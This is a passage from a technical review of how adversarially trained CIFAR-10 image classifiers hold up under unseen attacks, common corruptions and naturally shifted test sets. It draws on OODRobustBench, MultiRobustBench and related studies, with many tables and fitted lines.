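| PPGD | 0.5 | Loosely |
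| LPA | 0.5 | Hardly at all; R-squared near 0 |
| StAdv | 0.05 | Hardly at all; R-squared near 0 |

The result for StAdv agrees with Tramèr and Boneh's finding that an L-infinity-trained network has almost no resistance to small rotations and shifts. ReColor is not a norm attack, but the L-infinity score still predicts robustness to it well. How well the score predicts robustness to an attack seems to depend on whether the attack makes small changes to colour values, as L-infinity training does. The score predicts robustness to ReColor and L2 attacks less well when the analysis includes only the better models.

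OODRobustBench summarises threat shift by averaging accuracy over all six attacks. The effective robustness values that Li and colleagues report imply the following line for L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models:

$$\text{six-attack average} \approx 4.8 + 0.47 \times \text{L-infinity score}$$

Each additional point on the L-infinity score therefore goes with a gain of about 0.47 points in accuracy under the other attacks. Most of this gain must come from the two norm attacks and ReColor, since accuracy under StAdv and LPA barely rises with the L-infinity score. Several well-known networks lie close to the line.

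| Network | L-infinity score (MM5) | Six-attack average | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 70.7% | 35.8% | −2.1 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.7% | 33.6% | −2.4 |
| Carmon and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.8% | 31.1% | −1.7 |
| PGD training, WideResNet-34-20 | 53.5% | 27.9% | −1.9 |
| Fast adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 43.3% | 24.8% | −0.3 |

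From the bottom row to the top, the L-infinity score rises by 27.4 points and the six-attack average by 11.0. So the leaders of 2023 were more robust to unseen attacks than earlier networks, but this improvement was much smaller than their improvement on the leaderboard.

Li and colleagues also report that models with higher L-infinity scores lose more accuracy when the attack changes. Any slope below 1 produces this larger drop, and those models still score higher after the change. It is more worrying that the line, extended to a perfect L-infinity score, predicts an average accuracy of only 52% over the six attacks.

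Two kinds of robustness can be related even when the R-squared is near 0. If an attack is so strong that nearly every model fails, the scores bunch together near zero and leave little variation to predict. This is probably happening to some extent here. A ResNet-18 with an L-infinity score of 49.4% averages 45.5% against the two norm attacks and 19.1% against the other four. Those four scores add up to about 76 points, so if the network keeps 50% accuracy under ReColor, it averages less than 9% under the other three, below the 10% expected from guessing.

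Perceptual adversarial training, which trains networks on LPIPS-limited attacks, does give some protection against the same four attacks. A ResNet-50 trained this way averages 48.4% against them, but its L-infinity score is only 28.6%. The comparison favors this network because PPGD and LPA resemble the attacks it was trained on.

Two networks with almost the same L-infinity score can differ noticeably against attacks outside the leaderboard. Variation regularisation keeps L-infinity training but adds a penalty when two altered versions of one image produce different outputs. A ResNet-18 trained this way has an L-infinity score of 48.9%, compared with 49.4% for a ResNet-18 trained without the penalty. It averages 24.8% against the four non-norm attacks, 5.7 points more than the network without the penalty, but 43.3% against the two norm attacks, 2.2 points less. Its accuracy on unaltered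 images is also lower, at 72.9% compared with 83.4%.

### L2 and L1 scores of L-infinity-trained networks

Scionis and colleagues (July 2026) ran AutoAttack on 12 L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks with budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. One network scored 0% under all three. The other eleven scored 58% to 71% under L2 attack and 5% to 17% under L1 attack. Six of them, named after their developers, show the range.

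| Network | L-infinity score | L2 score | L1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 67.8% | 71.1% | 11.3% |
| Gowal, first network | 66.5% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Rebuffi | 61.9% | 67.3% | 14.7% |
| Gowal, second network | 58.6% | 65.8% | 11.1% |
| Addepalli | 51.1% | 58.4% | 16.5% |
| Engstrom | 51.0% | 59.3% | 4.7% |

A line fitted to all eleven networks rises by 0.59 points in L2 score for each point of L-infinity score, with an R-squared of 0.75, which agrees well with the larger study. The same calculation for L1 gives a slope of almost zero and an R-squared below 0.01. Eleven networks are too few to establish that the L-infinity score never helps predict the L1 score, but the two networks at the bottom of the table, Addepalli's and Engstrom's, have the same L-infinity score and L1 scores that differ by a factor of 3.5.

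The geometry of the budgets can explain the difference between L2 and L1. An L1 attacker with a budget of 12 can change twelve colour values by the full range from 0 to 1, and L-infinity training does not prepare a network for changes that large. An L2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change any one value by at most half the range.

Ten of the eleven networks score higher under L2 attack than under the L-infinity attack they trained against, because an L2 budget of 0.5 is a milder test for them than an L-infinity budget of 8/255. A high L2 score is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the change in L2 score from one network to the next is better evidence of whether gains carry over.

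The scores were measured on 1,000 test images, so each has a standard error of up to about 1.6 points, and small gaps could be due to chance. The attacks seem strong enough. Scionis and colleagues repeated the tests with a larger set of attacks, which lowered the L2 scores of these eleven networks by at most 1.5 points. Croce and Hein's earlier L2 and L1 measurements of the top network from 2020 fall in the same range.

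Individual networks can still depart from this pattern. Gowal's first network beats Rebuffi's by 4.6 points under L-infinity attack but trails it by 3.1 points under L2 attack and 5.6 under L1 attack. The choice of budget does not explain this reversal. Scionis and colleagues also ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences by the area under the whole curve of accuracy against budget, using the larger set of attacks, and Gowal's first network came first for L-infinity but sixteenth for L2. Rebuffi's came sixth for L-infinity but was the best of the L-infinity-trained networks for L2, L1 and L0, which counts how many values the attacker changes.

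The 12 networks do not include those of Bartoldson and colleagues or Wu and colleagues, which lead the L-infinity table. The Wang network is probably not the 2023 record holder, because its L-infinity score of 67.8% is much closer to the 67.3% that Li and colleagues measured for Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 than to the record holder's 70.7%. The evidence on L2 transfer therefore covers only networks that score at least about six points below the current top of the leaderboard.

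### Networks trained against L2 attacks

In OODRobustBench, L2-trained CIFAR-10 networks lose 42 points on average under threat shift, and L-infinity-trained ones lose 18. This gap does not show that L-infinity training generalises better, because the two groups were tested with different attack budgets. The L2-trained networks face an L2 budget of 1.0, twice their training budget, and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The L-infinity-trained networks face an L-infinity budget only one and a half times their training budget, and a mild L2 budget of 0.5.

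The L2-trained networks also start from higher scores, so they can fall further. With Wang and colleagues' recipe, for example, the L2-trained WideResNet-70-16 falls from 85.0% to an average of 36.7% over its six unseen attacks, a loss of 48 points. The L-infinity-trained version falls from 70.7% to 35.8%, a loss of 35 points. Their averages are less than a point apart, although the two networks faced different norm attacks.

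Using the same budgets for all networks makes the comparison clearer. These averages come from Scionis and colleagues' AutoAttack results and again exclude the network that scored zero.

| Training attack | Networks | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 11 | 60.7% | 65.6% | 10.2% |
| L2 | 4 | 37.6% | 73.5% | 33.7% |
| L1 | 1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |

On average, L2-trained networks score 23 points lower than L-infinity-trained networks under L-infinity attack and about 23 points higher under L1 attack. Neither group is more robust in general. Each does best on attacks that resemble its training, and L2 lies between the other two norms. The networks also differ in size, training data and method, so the averages only roughly indicate the effect of the training norm.

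The L2-trained models also show why extending fitted lines is risky. Li and colleagues' line for these models predicts a six-attack average of 35% at a perfect L2 score, but Wang and colleagues' network averages more than that with an L2 score of 85.0%. The published L2-trained models follow a different trend from those Li and colleagues trained, and a single line through both groups fits neither well. The corresponding prediction of 52% for L-infinity-trained models may be more reliable, because the two groups are less clearly separated there, but it is still an extrapolation of about 30 points.

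### Average and worst-case results in MultiRobustBench

An average over six attacks can hide a complete failure against one of them. Dai and colleagues examined both the average and the worst case for 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks, using nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all.

The nine types are L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, StAdv, ReColor, an LPIPS attack that combines PPGD and LPA, an elastic attack and two JPEG attacks. The elastic attack resembles StAdv but smooths the displacements over a wider area, so whole parts of the image bend together. The JPEG attacks alter the numbers that represent an image in compressed form, with either an L1 or an L-infinity limit on the change.

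Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, so raw accuracies are difficult to average. Dai and colleagues therefore compared each network with a specialist. For each attack P they trained three ResNet-18 networks against P itself and took their average accuracy, acc\*(P), as the reference. The score of a network h against P is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

A score of 100 means the network does as well as a small network trained for exactly that attack. The leaderboard reports the average score over all attacks, including the case with no attack, and the lowest score.

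A network trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together has the best average, 67.8. Rebuffi and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10, trained only against L2 attacks, comes second with 65.4. The version trained with the same recipe against L-infinity attacks comes seventh, below a network that used no adversarial training, only penalties that make its responses to random changes more stable. A strong L-infinity result did not bring a high rank on this broader test, but 16 networks are too few to estimate how the two are related.

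The worst-case results are far lower. The best worst-case ratio is 3.3, so that network's accuracy on its worst attack is at most 3.3%. On their worst attacks, all 16 networks score below the 10% expected from random guessing. Attacks that move pixels are generally the hardest. The highest average ratio for any network is 38.5 against elastic attacks and 50.4 against StAdv. The L-infinity-trained network from Rebuffi and colleagues has the highest ratio against elastic attacks, so L-infinity training does not always leave a network weaker than others against spatial attacks.

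A strong enough attack will make every useful network do worse than random guessing, so such a score is less damning than it sounds. A classifier that ignores the image and always answers "cat" scores 10% under any attack, because no change to the image can affect its answer. The strongest attacks in the set have an L2 budget of 2.5, five times RobustBench's, and an L-infinity budget of 0.1, about three times RobustBench's. Dai and colleagues saw the worst-case ratio start high during training, when the networks were effectively guessing, and collapse as they learned.

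Dividing by the specialist's accuracy only partly solves the problem. A specialist reduced to guessing still gets 10%, so a ratio of 3.3% could mean 0.33% accuracy against an attack that no network can resist, or 2% against an attack that the specialist resists 60% of the time. The worst-case ranking shows that each of the 16 networks fails almost completely against at least one attack in the set, but it doesn't show whether they would fail at the budgets used on RobustBench.

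### Three methods far above the line

A few L-infinity-trained networks do much better in OODRobustBench than the line predicts.

Hypersphere embedding, published by Pang and colleagues in 2020, rescales a network's internal description of an image and each class's weights to length 1, so the score for a class depends only on the angle between the two. The network that uses it ranks 70th by L-infinity score and third by overall robustness under threat shift and dataset shift.

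MMA training, which Ding and colleagues also published in 2020, gives each image its own perturbation budget instead of using a single one for all images. It searches for the nearest decision boundary around each image and tries to push that boundary further away. Adaptive smoothing, from Bai and colleagues in 2023, blends the outputs of a robust WideResNet-70-16 with those of a more accurate ResNet-152 that has no robust training. It ranks second by L-infinity score and first overall.

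The table compares each method with an adversarially trained network that has a similar L-infinity score. The last two columns give the distance, in points, from Li and colleagues' fitted lines.

| Network | L-infinity score | Six-attack average | Distance from line, threat shift | Distance from line, dataset shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.8% | 46.2% | +16.2 | −0.7 |
| PGD training, same network design | 53.5% | 27.9% | −1.9 | −0.9 |
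| MMA training | 41.9% | 35.1% | +10.7 | 0.0 |
| PGD training by Li and colleagues | 39.0% | 21.8% | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 69.5% | 46.7% | +9.4 | −1.0 |
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.0% | 34.0% | −1.7 | +0.7 |

These differences are very large. Hypersphere embedding beats the comparable PGD network by an average of 18.3 points over the six attacks. If the two networks do about equally well against the two norm attacks, as their L-infinity scores suggest, hypersphere embedding must lead by about 27 points on average across the other four. Li and colleagues call the three methods promising but write that they have not explained the outliers.

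The high scores could reflect real robustness or attacks that fail on these networks. Several details point towards failed attacks, without proving it.

The advantage appears only under threat shift. Under dataset shift, all three methods lie within about a point of the line. Li and colleagues had checked MM5, the attack used for dataset shift, against AutoAttack on both ordinary and shifted images. They report no comparable check for StAdv, ReColor, PPGD and LPA, which they ran with one fixed setting taken from earlier work. The methods therefore do best where the evaluation is least certain, but the same pattern would appear if they really did resist non-norm attacks and nothing else.

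MM5 overestimated the robustness of only two of the RobustBench models it was checked on, an MMA network and one from Xu and colleagues. Li and colleagues switched to the stronger MM+ attack for both, so the L-infinity scores in the table should be sound. The network from Xu and colleagues also lies above the threat-shift line, by about 2 points. MMA's advantage also disappears in the L2 rankings, where an L2-trained MMA network ranks 19th by L2 score and 20th overall, averaging only 16.5% over its unseen attacks. If MMA training gave broad protection, this network would probably have shown some of it too.

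Hypersphere embedding could weaken the attacks directly through the scale of its class scores. These scores are cosines of angles, so before any rescaling they all lie between −1 and 1, while an ordinary network's scores can be many points apart. StAdv and ReColor add a smoothness penalty to a term that depends on the gap between class scores. If the scores shrink, that term shrinks but the penalty does not, so the attack gives more weight to smoothness and less to fooling the network. One of AutoAttack's losses avoids this problem. Li and colleagues did not test how much the scale matters, which depends on the penalty's weight.

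The adaptive smoothing result may also overstate robustness. The model blends a WideResNet-70-16 with a network that has no robust training, and it averages 46.7% over the six attacks. The best ordinary WideResNet-70-16 in the benchmark averages 35.8%. The blend may do better because the two networks make different mistakes and each compensates for some of the other's. But blending also complicates the path from image to output, which can leave a gradient-based attack with poor directions to follow.

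Better attacks could show whether the three outliers' scores are real. One could rescale the class scores before running StAdv and ReColor, give all four attacks more steps and restarts, and add Square Attack. One could also create altered images on an ordinary adversarially trained network and test the three outliers on them. If those images fooled the outliers more often than the direct attacks did, the direct attacks must have failed. If the scores held up, a 2020 network would beat the 2023 L-infinity record holder by 10 points on unseen attacks, despite its L-infinity score being 17 points lower.

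## Published models tested on common corruptions

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate on average than normally trained ones on CIFAR-10 images degraded by weather, camera faults or file compression, but they are less accurate on images with fog or low contrast. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy on unaltered images predicts accuracy on corrupted images better than the L-infinity score does.

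### What CIFAR-10-C measures

Hendrycks and Dietterich published CIFAR-10-C in 2019. They applied 15 artificial corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which gives 750,000 corrupted images.

| Family | Corruptions | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Random errors in the colour values |
| Blur | Defocus, motion, glass, zoom | Neighbouring pixels run together |
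| Weather | Snow, frost, fog | Flakes, ice or haze cover the picture |
| Digital | Brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Faults from exposure, processing or storage |

Corruption accuracy is the share of these images that a network labels correctly without an attack. Adversarial robustness on corrupted images is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker alters them within the usual L-infinity budget. Some networks do very well on one measure and very badly on the other.

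The corruptions come from software, and Croce and colleagues warn that they may differ from corruptions in the real world.

### Corruption accuracy follows ordinary accuracy

In 2021 Croce and colleagues tested 39 L-infinity-trained networks from RobustBench on CIFAR-10-C. Networks with higher L-infinity scores tended to have higher corruption accuracy. Overall, adversarially trained networks did better than normally trained ones, and the 17 L2-trained networks in the study did best. But the networks with higher L-infinity scores often had higher accuracy on unaltered images too, and that alone could explain their higher corruption accuracy.

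Li and colleagues later tested a much larger collection of networks and found no evident correlation between L-infinity scores and accuracy on shifted images. The two studies differ mainly in their choice of networks. Li and colleagues trained many of their own, and some of their training recipes produced networks with high ordinary accuracy and poor robustness. With those networks included, L-infinity scores no longer correlate with ordinary accuracy, and the correlation with shifted accuracy disappears as a result.

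Individual networks show the same pattern. The last column below is an average that gives equal weight to the 15 corruptions and to four sets of naturally shifted images, because Li and colleagues publish only this combined figure for each network.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | L-infinity score | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 93.6% | 64.7% | 77.2% |
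| ResNet-50 trained against ReColor | 93.4% | 8.5% | 78.0% |
| Wang and colleagues (2023), WideResNet-70-16 | 93.2% | 70.7% | 76.0% |
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16, generated images | 88.7% | 66.2% | 70.6% |
| PGD training, WideResNet-34-20 | 85.3% | 53.5% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-50 trained against four attacks in random order | 85.2% | 22.1% | 67.7% |
| Variation regularisation, ResNet-18 | 72.9% | 48.9% | 56.4% |

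The ReColor-trained network has almost the same ordinary accuracy as the 2023 record holder and labels slightly more shifted images correctly, even though its L-infinity score is 62 points lower. Li and colleagues fitted a line to all the L-infinity-trained networks, in which accuracy on shifted images rises by about 0.94 points for each point of ordinary accuracy. A method that raises the L-infinity score without changing ordinary accuracy should therefore do little for accuracy on corrupted images.

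The advantage of L2-trained networks also comes largely from their higher accuracy on unaltered images. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 with extra photographs under each norm. The L2 version labels 79.9% of shifted images correctly and the L-infinity version 74.8%, but the L2 version is also 3.5 points more accurate on unaltered images. Their L2 network trained with generated images nearly matches the same L-infinity network on unaltered images (92.4% and 92.2%) and leads it by only about one point on shifted images.

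Newer networks fit the pattern. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of one network on different tasks, such as classifying unaltered images or resisting one kind of attack. They periodically averaged the copies' weights and restarted every copy from the average. The ResNet-18 results include three versions of this method and one network trained on both kinds of attack together.

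| Training tasks | Ordinary accuracy | L-infinity score | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist: unaltered images and L-infinity | 89.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| Generalist: unaltered images, L-infinity and L2 | 88.0% | 43.2% | 77.8% |
| Generalist: L-infinity and L2 | 86.9% | 46.2% | 76.4% |
| Joint training: L-infinity and L2 | 85.6% | 39.5% | 74.0% |

Of the three Generalist networks, the one with the highest L-infinity score has the lowest corruption accuracy. The same is true when Generalist is used to train a larger WideResNet-32-10. The differences are only one or two points, and all these networks score at least 20 points below the L-infinity leaders.

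Some other figures in that study look wrong. Three methods for resisting attacks in several norms get between 37% and 54% on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-18, although their ordinary accuracy is between 73% and 83%. One of the three is MSD. Li and colleagues tested a network that combines MSD with another technique, and its accuracy on shifted images was within a point of their line. The study also describes its results as accuracy at the highest severity, but they are high enough to be averages over all five levels.

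Neither study includes the networks that have led the L-infinity ranking since 2024, so their corruption accuracy remains an extrapolation from older models.

### How reliable the link with ordinary accuracy is

Ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on corrupted images much better for adversarially trained networks than for normally trained ones. In 2021, Miller and colleagues found that the ordinary accuracy of normally trained networks was almost unrelated to their accuracy under Gaussian noise (R-squared near 0). Li and colleagues found an R-squared of 0.84 for L-infinity-trained networks. The difference was similar for shot noise.

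Li and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, which damages normally trained networks badly and by very different amounts. Adversarial training limits the damage, so differences in corruption accuracy come less from the noise and more from how good the network was to begin with. The comparison uses two separate collections of networks, which may also explain part of the difference. Miller and colleagues also rescaled their data to make the relationship more linear, so the rescaling is unlikely to explain their low value.

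An R-squared of 0.84 is still lower than for most other corruptions, where it exceeds 0.9. Noise, fog and contrast fit the line least well. The fit also gets worse when the analysis leaves out weaker networks, particularly for those corruptions and for glass blur and frost. The networks furthest from the line are therefore mostly strong published ones, which people are more likely to use. Their training methods vary more than those of the networks Li and colleagues trained, which probably explains the wider scatter.

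### Average corruptions and the worst ones

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, compared adversarially trained networks with a normally trained one. They used the 12 corruptions other than noise, all at the highest severity, as well as Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation.

They also tested corruptions chosen by an attacker. A generative model was trained on pairs of clean and corrupted images to produce the 12 corruptions and blends of them, controlled by a list of numbers. The attacker could search for numbers that made a classifier fail. The last column shows accuracy under this attack when the search range was just wide enough to include half of the real corruptions.

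| Training | Ordinary accuracy | 12 corruptions | 3 further corruptions | Chosen by an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% |
| L-infinity (Carmon and colleagues) | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% |
| L2 (Engstrom and colleagues) | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 48.1% |

Both adversarially trained networks did better than the normally trained one on corrupted images, despite lower accuracy on clean images. Clean accuracy therefore can't be used to compare how networks from the two kinds of training handle corruptions. This test left out noise, so the improvement isn't limited to noise.

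The L2 network does better on average corruptions, while the L-infinity network does slightly better against the attacker. The L-infinity network still leads by two or three points when the attacker's range is narrower or wider. This compares only one network of each kind, and they were trained on different data, so the small lead may not be due to the norm. The large advantage both have over the normal network is more convincing, since adversarial training more than doubled accuracy against corruptions that neither had seen in training.

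### Fine detail and coarse patterns

Yin and colleagues explained in 2019 why adversarial training helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Coarse waves, with few cycles across the picture, carry broad areas of light and dark, and fine waves carry edges and texture. Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 test images, each with the same L2 length, and recorded how often a network misclassified the images.

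A normally trained network was sensitive to all but the coarsest waves. Adversarial training made the network much more resistant to fine waves but less resistant to some of the coarsest. This is probably because fine detail in photographs is usually faint enough for an attacker to erase, so the network learns to depend on coarse patterns.

Noise mostly affects fine waves. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image contains 1,024 wave components, and only 81 of them are coarse, with four cycles or fewer in each direction. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all the components on average, so about 92% of it falls on the finer ones. Blur removes fine waves, which has little effect on accuracy if the network hardly uses them.

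Fog consists mainly of low-frequency patterns. Lowering the contrast weakens all frequencies by the same proportion, so the low frequencies, which are strongest in photographs, lose the most. In both cases, an adversarially trained network loses information it depends on, and it makes little use of fine detail that could compensate. This fits the accuracy gains on noise and losses on fog and contrast that Ford and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

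Frequency explains less on ImageNet. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested two pairs of ImageNet networks, each with one normally trained and one L-infinity-trained network. The figures are averages over five severities.

| Corruption | ResNet-50, normal | ResNet-50, L-infinity | ResNet-152, normal | ResNet-152, L-infinity |
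|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% | 35.2% |
| Defocus blur | 38.7% | 21.4% | 45.1% | 22.1% |
| Glass blur | 26.8% | 30.8% | 32.8% | 31.7% |
| Snow | 32.5% | 24.4% | 38.7% | 42.0% |
| Fog | 45.8% | 5.8% | 49.1% | 4.6% |
| Contrast | 39.1% | 7.8% | 42.8% | 9.3% |
| Pixelation | 44.8% | 53.4% | 50.5% | 54.1% |
| JPEG compression | 53.4% | 56.3% | 60.5% | 58.0% |
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2% | 29.1% | 45.0% | 35.0% |

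The frequency account predicts the huge losses on fog and contrast, and the gains on pixelation, which destroys fine detail. But defocus blur also destroys fine detail, and accuracy on it falls by about 17 points in one pair and 23 in the other. Frequency alone can't explain that drop or the lack of any gain on noise.

### Why ImageNet gives a different answer

Rusak and colleagues concluded that adversarial training doesn't make networks robust to common corruptions, but noted that results from two earlier studies contradicted this. One of those studies used adversarial logit pairing on Tiny ImageNet, and later work showed that this method did not improve adversarial robustness. The serious conflict is therefore with Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results.

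Both results can be right. They differ partly because adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by different amounts. In a separate test by Rusak and colleagues, ordinary accuracy was 75.2% for the normal ResNet-50 and 60.5% for the adversarially trained one. This 14.7-point loss is larger than the 10.1 points lost on corrupted images. In Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 comparison, the L-infinity network lost only 5.5 points of ordinary accuracy, which was small enough to allow an overall gain on corrupted images.

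Whether adversarial training helps also depends on the measure. The ImageNet ResNet-50 loses 31 points of accuracy to corruption after adversarial training, compared with 36 after normal training. But it keeps a slightly smaller share of its ordinary accuracy, 48% compared with 52%. Accuracy on corrupted images matters most to someone choosing a network, and normal training is clearly better by that measure here.

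Two of the 15 corruptions, fog and contrast, account for about half of the average accuracy loss in each ImageNet pair. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on both by 31 to 45 points on ImageNet and by 15 to 18 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, gains on noise more than offset these losses, but on ImageNet accuracy on noise does not improve. Some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes differ only in small details, so a network that discards fine detail may lose more accuracy there.

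The training budget probably also matters. Xie and colleagues trained the ResNet-152 with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, four times the budget that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. A smaller budget would let the network use more detail, and Kireev and colleagues reported in 2022 that adversarial training helps with corruptions if the budget is well chosen. Two pairs of ImageNet networks, at least one of them trained with a very large budget, are not good evidence that L-infinity gains on CIFAR-10 reduce corruption accuracy.

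Adversarial training can be a poor way to improve accuracy on corrupted images. Rusak and colleagues continued training the normal ResNet-50 with strong Gaussian noise on half of the images. Accuracy on the 15 corruptions rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, and ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Some of the gain comes from training on one of the test corruptions, but accuracy on the 12 corruptions other than noise also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%.

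### When an attacker alters corrupted images

The L-infinity score is a much better guide once an attacker is present. Croce and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between robustness on CIFAR-10 and robustness on CIFAR-10-C, and Li and colleagues found an R-squared above 0.9 for most corruptions. Their fitted line for L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks is approximately

$$\text{robustness under dataset shift} \approx -5.2 + 0.71 \times \text{L-infinity score}$$

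where the left side again gives half the weight to corruptions and half to naturally shifted images. The conversion rate of 0.71 is well above the 0.47 for the six unseen attacks. From fast adversarial training on a ResNet-18 to Wang and colleagues' 2023 network, robustness under dataset shift rises from 25.3% to 44.4%.

The drop in robustness again varies widely between corruptions. On average, Gaussian noise lowers robustness by 9 points, shot noise by 8 and impulse noise by 12, but fog lowers it by 30 and contrast by 32. On ImageNet, the conversion rate for fog is only about 0.1, so a 10-point gain in L-infinity score raises robustness in fog by about one point.

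High corruption accuracy does not imply this kind of robustness. Li and colleagues tested two methods from the top of RobustBench's corruption ranking: CARD-Deck, which combines compressed networks, and PLAT, from Kireev and colleagues.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images | L-infinity score | Robustness on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
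| PLAT, ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD training, ResNet-18 | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |

CARD-Deck ranked first for corruptions at the time, but an attacker can fool it on almost every image. Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained ImageNet network is also vulnerable, but less so. Its accuracy was 28.1% under an L-infinity budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The normal network's accuracy was 10 points lower, while the adversarially trained network's was 58.5%.

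A network can also have good corruption accuracy and a good L-infinity score but lose most of its robustness when the image is noisy. This happened to a WideResNet-28-10 trained with HAT, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's method for reducing the loss of ordinary accuracy that adversarial training causes. Its robustness fell by 46 points under Gaussian noise, 43 under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise. Its L-infinity score is 60.9%, so it resisted attacks on only about 15% of the images with Gaussian noise.

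Accuracy without an attacker barely revealed the problem. Another WideResNet-28-10, trained with adversarial weight perturbation, is a close match on every other measure.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images | L-infinity score | Robustness on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 88.1% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 35.1% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 88.2% | 69.8% | 60.1% | 38.2% |

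The gap in the last column is only 3.1 points because the three types of noise make up just a tenth of the average. It still helped move the HAT network from 22nd place by L-infinity score to 57th for overall robustness under threat shift and dataset shift. A weak attack can't explain the result, because a stronger one could only lower the figure for noisy images further.

Li and colleagues did not find the cause. None of the three other HAT networks on RobustBench has the problem, including one that also trained on generated images, so HAT itself is probably not the cause. Sudden losses under noise occurred consistently in networks trained with AutoAugment or IDBH, two sets of random image transformations, but not with the other sets Li and colleagues tested. They suspect a transformation that only AutoAugment and IDBH use. Networks trained with Debenedetti and colleagues' 2023 recipe for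 robust vision transformers also lost unusually much robustness under Gaussian and shot noise. That recipe combines many techniques, and nobody has yet tested them one at a time.

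## Published models tested on naturally shifted images

CIFAR-10 networks with higher L-infinity scores also resist L-infinity attacks better on new photographs of the same kinds of object. Without an attack, accuracy on new photographs depends mainly on accuracy on the original test images. Artistic renditions are a much harder test, and the L-infinity score predicts a network's robustness on them less well.

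### The four test sets

A natural shift leaves the images unaltered and changes where they come from. OODRobustBench uses four naturally shifted test sets for CIFAR-10.

| Test set | Source of the images | Number used | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 came from | 2,000 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | Tiny Images | 2,000 | 10 |
| CINIC-10 | ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels | 10,000 | 10 |
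| CIFAR10-R | Artistic renditions from ImageNet-R, shrunk the same way | Up to 10,000 | 8 |

CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 were collected by following the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as possible, so they test the mildest shift. The CINIC-10 test set includes 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, which Li and colleagues left out.

Li and colleagues made CIFAR10-R themselves, and it has no airplanes or horses because ImageNet-R has no matching images. Croce and colleagues found that robustness varies widely between classes, so leaving out two classes could change a network's average even if the artistic style had no effect.

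RobustBench lists the corruption accuracy of Rebuffi and colleagues' L-infinity-trained WideResNet-70-16, so the natural and corruption halves of Li and colleagues' combined figure can be separated for this network. It correctly classifies 92.2% of ordinary test images and 82.8% of corrupted ones, and its combined figure is 74.8%, so its average accuracy on the four natural sets must be about 67%. Compared with ordinary test images, its accuracy is about 25 points lower on the naturally shifted images and about 9 points lower on the corrupted ones.

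### Accuracy and robustness on the new images

In 2021 Croce and colleagues tested RobustBench's L-infinity-trained networks on CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10. Networks with higher L-infinity scores tended to be more accurate on both sets, and they resisted AutoAttack better there. As with corruptions, higher ordinary accuracy could explain the accuracy result.

In Li and colleagues' larger study, natural shifts mostly follow the same pattern as corruptions. Ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on the shifted images, and the L-infinity score predicts robustness on them. For most shifts, both relationships have an R-squared above 0.9.

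CIFAR10-R is the exception among the natural sets, with robustness falling by 38 points on average, compared with 18 points across all dataset shifts. A network with an L-infinity score of 50% that lost the average 38 points would resist attacks on only 12% of CIFAR10-R images. CIFAR10-R has an eighth of the weight in the combined average, so it accounts for nearly 5 of the 18 points.

The line also fits CIFAR10-R less well. As with noise and fog, most of the scatter comes from strong published networks.

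Researchers may be able to estimate robustness on new photographs without labelling them. Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of robust networks assigned the same class to attacked images. Agreement on CIFAR-10 predicted agreement on CIFAR-10.1 with an R-squared of 0.99. In 2022, Baek and colleagues developed a way to estimate ordinary accuracy from agreement between networks, and Li and colleagues' result suggests that it also works for robustness.

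### Why the leading network loses the most points

Networks with higher L-infinity scores lose more points of robustness when the images change. The figures below again combine natural shifts and corruptions.

| Network | L-infinity score | Robustness on shifted images | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2023), WideResNet-70-16 | 70.7% | 44.4% | 26.3 | 63% |
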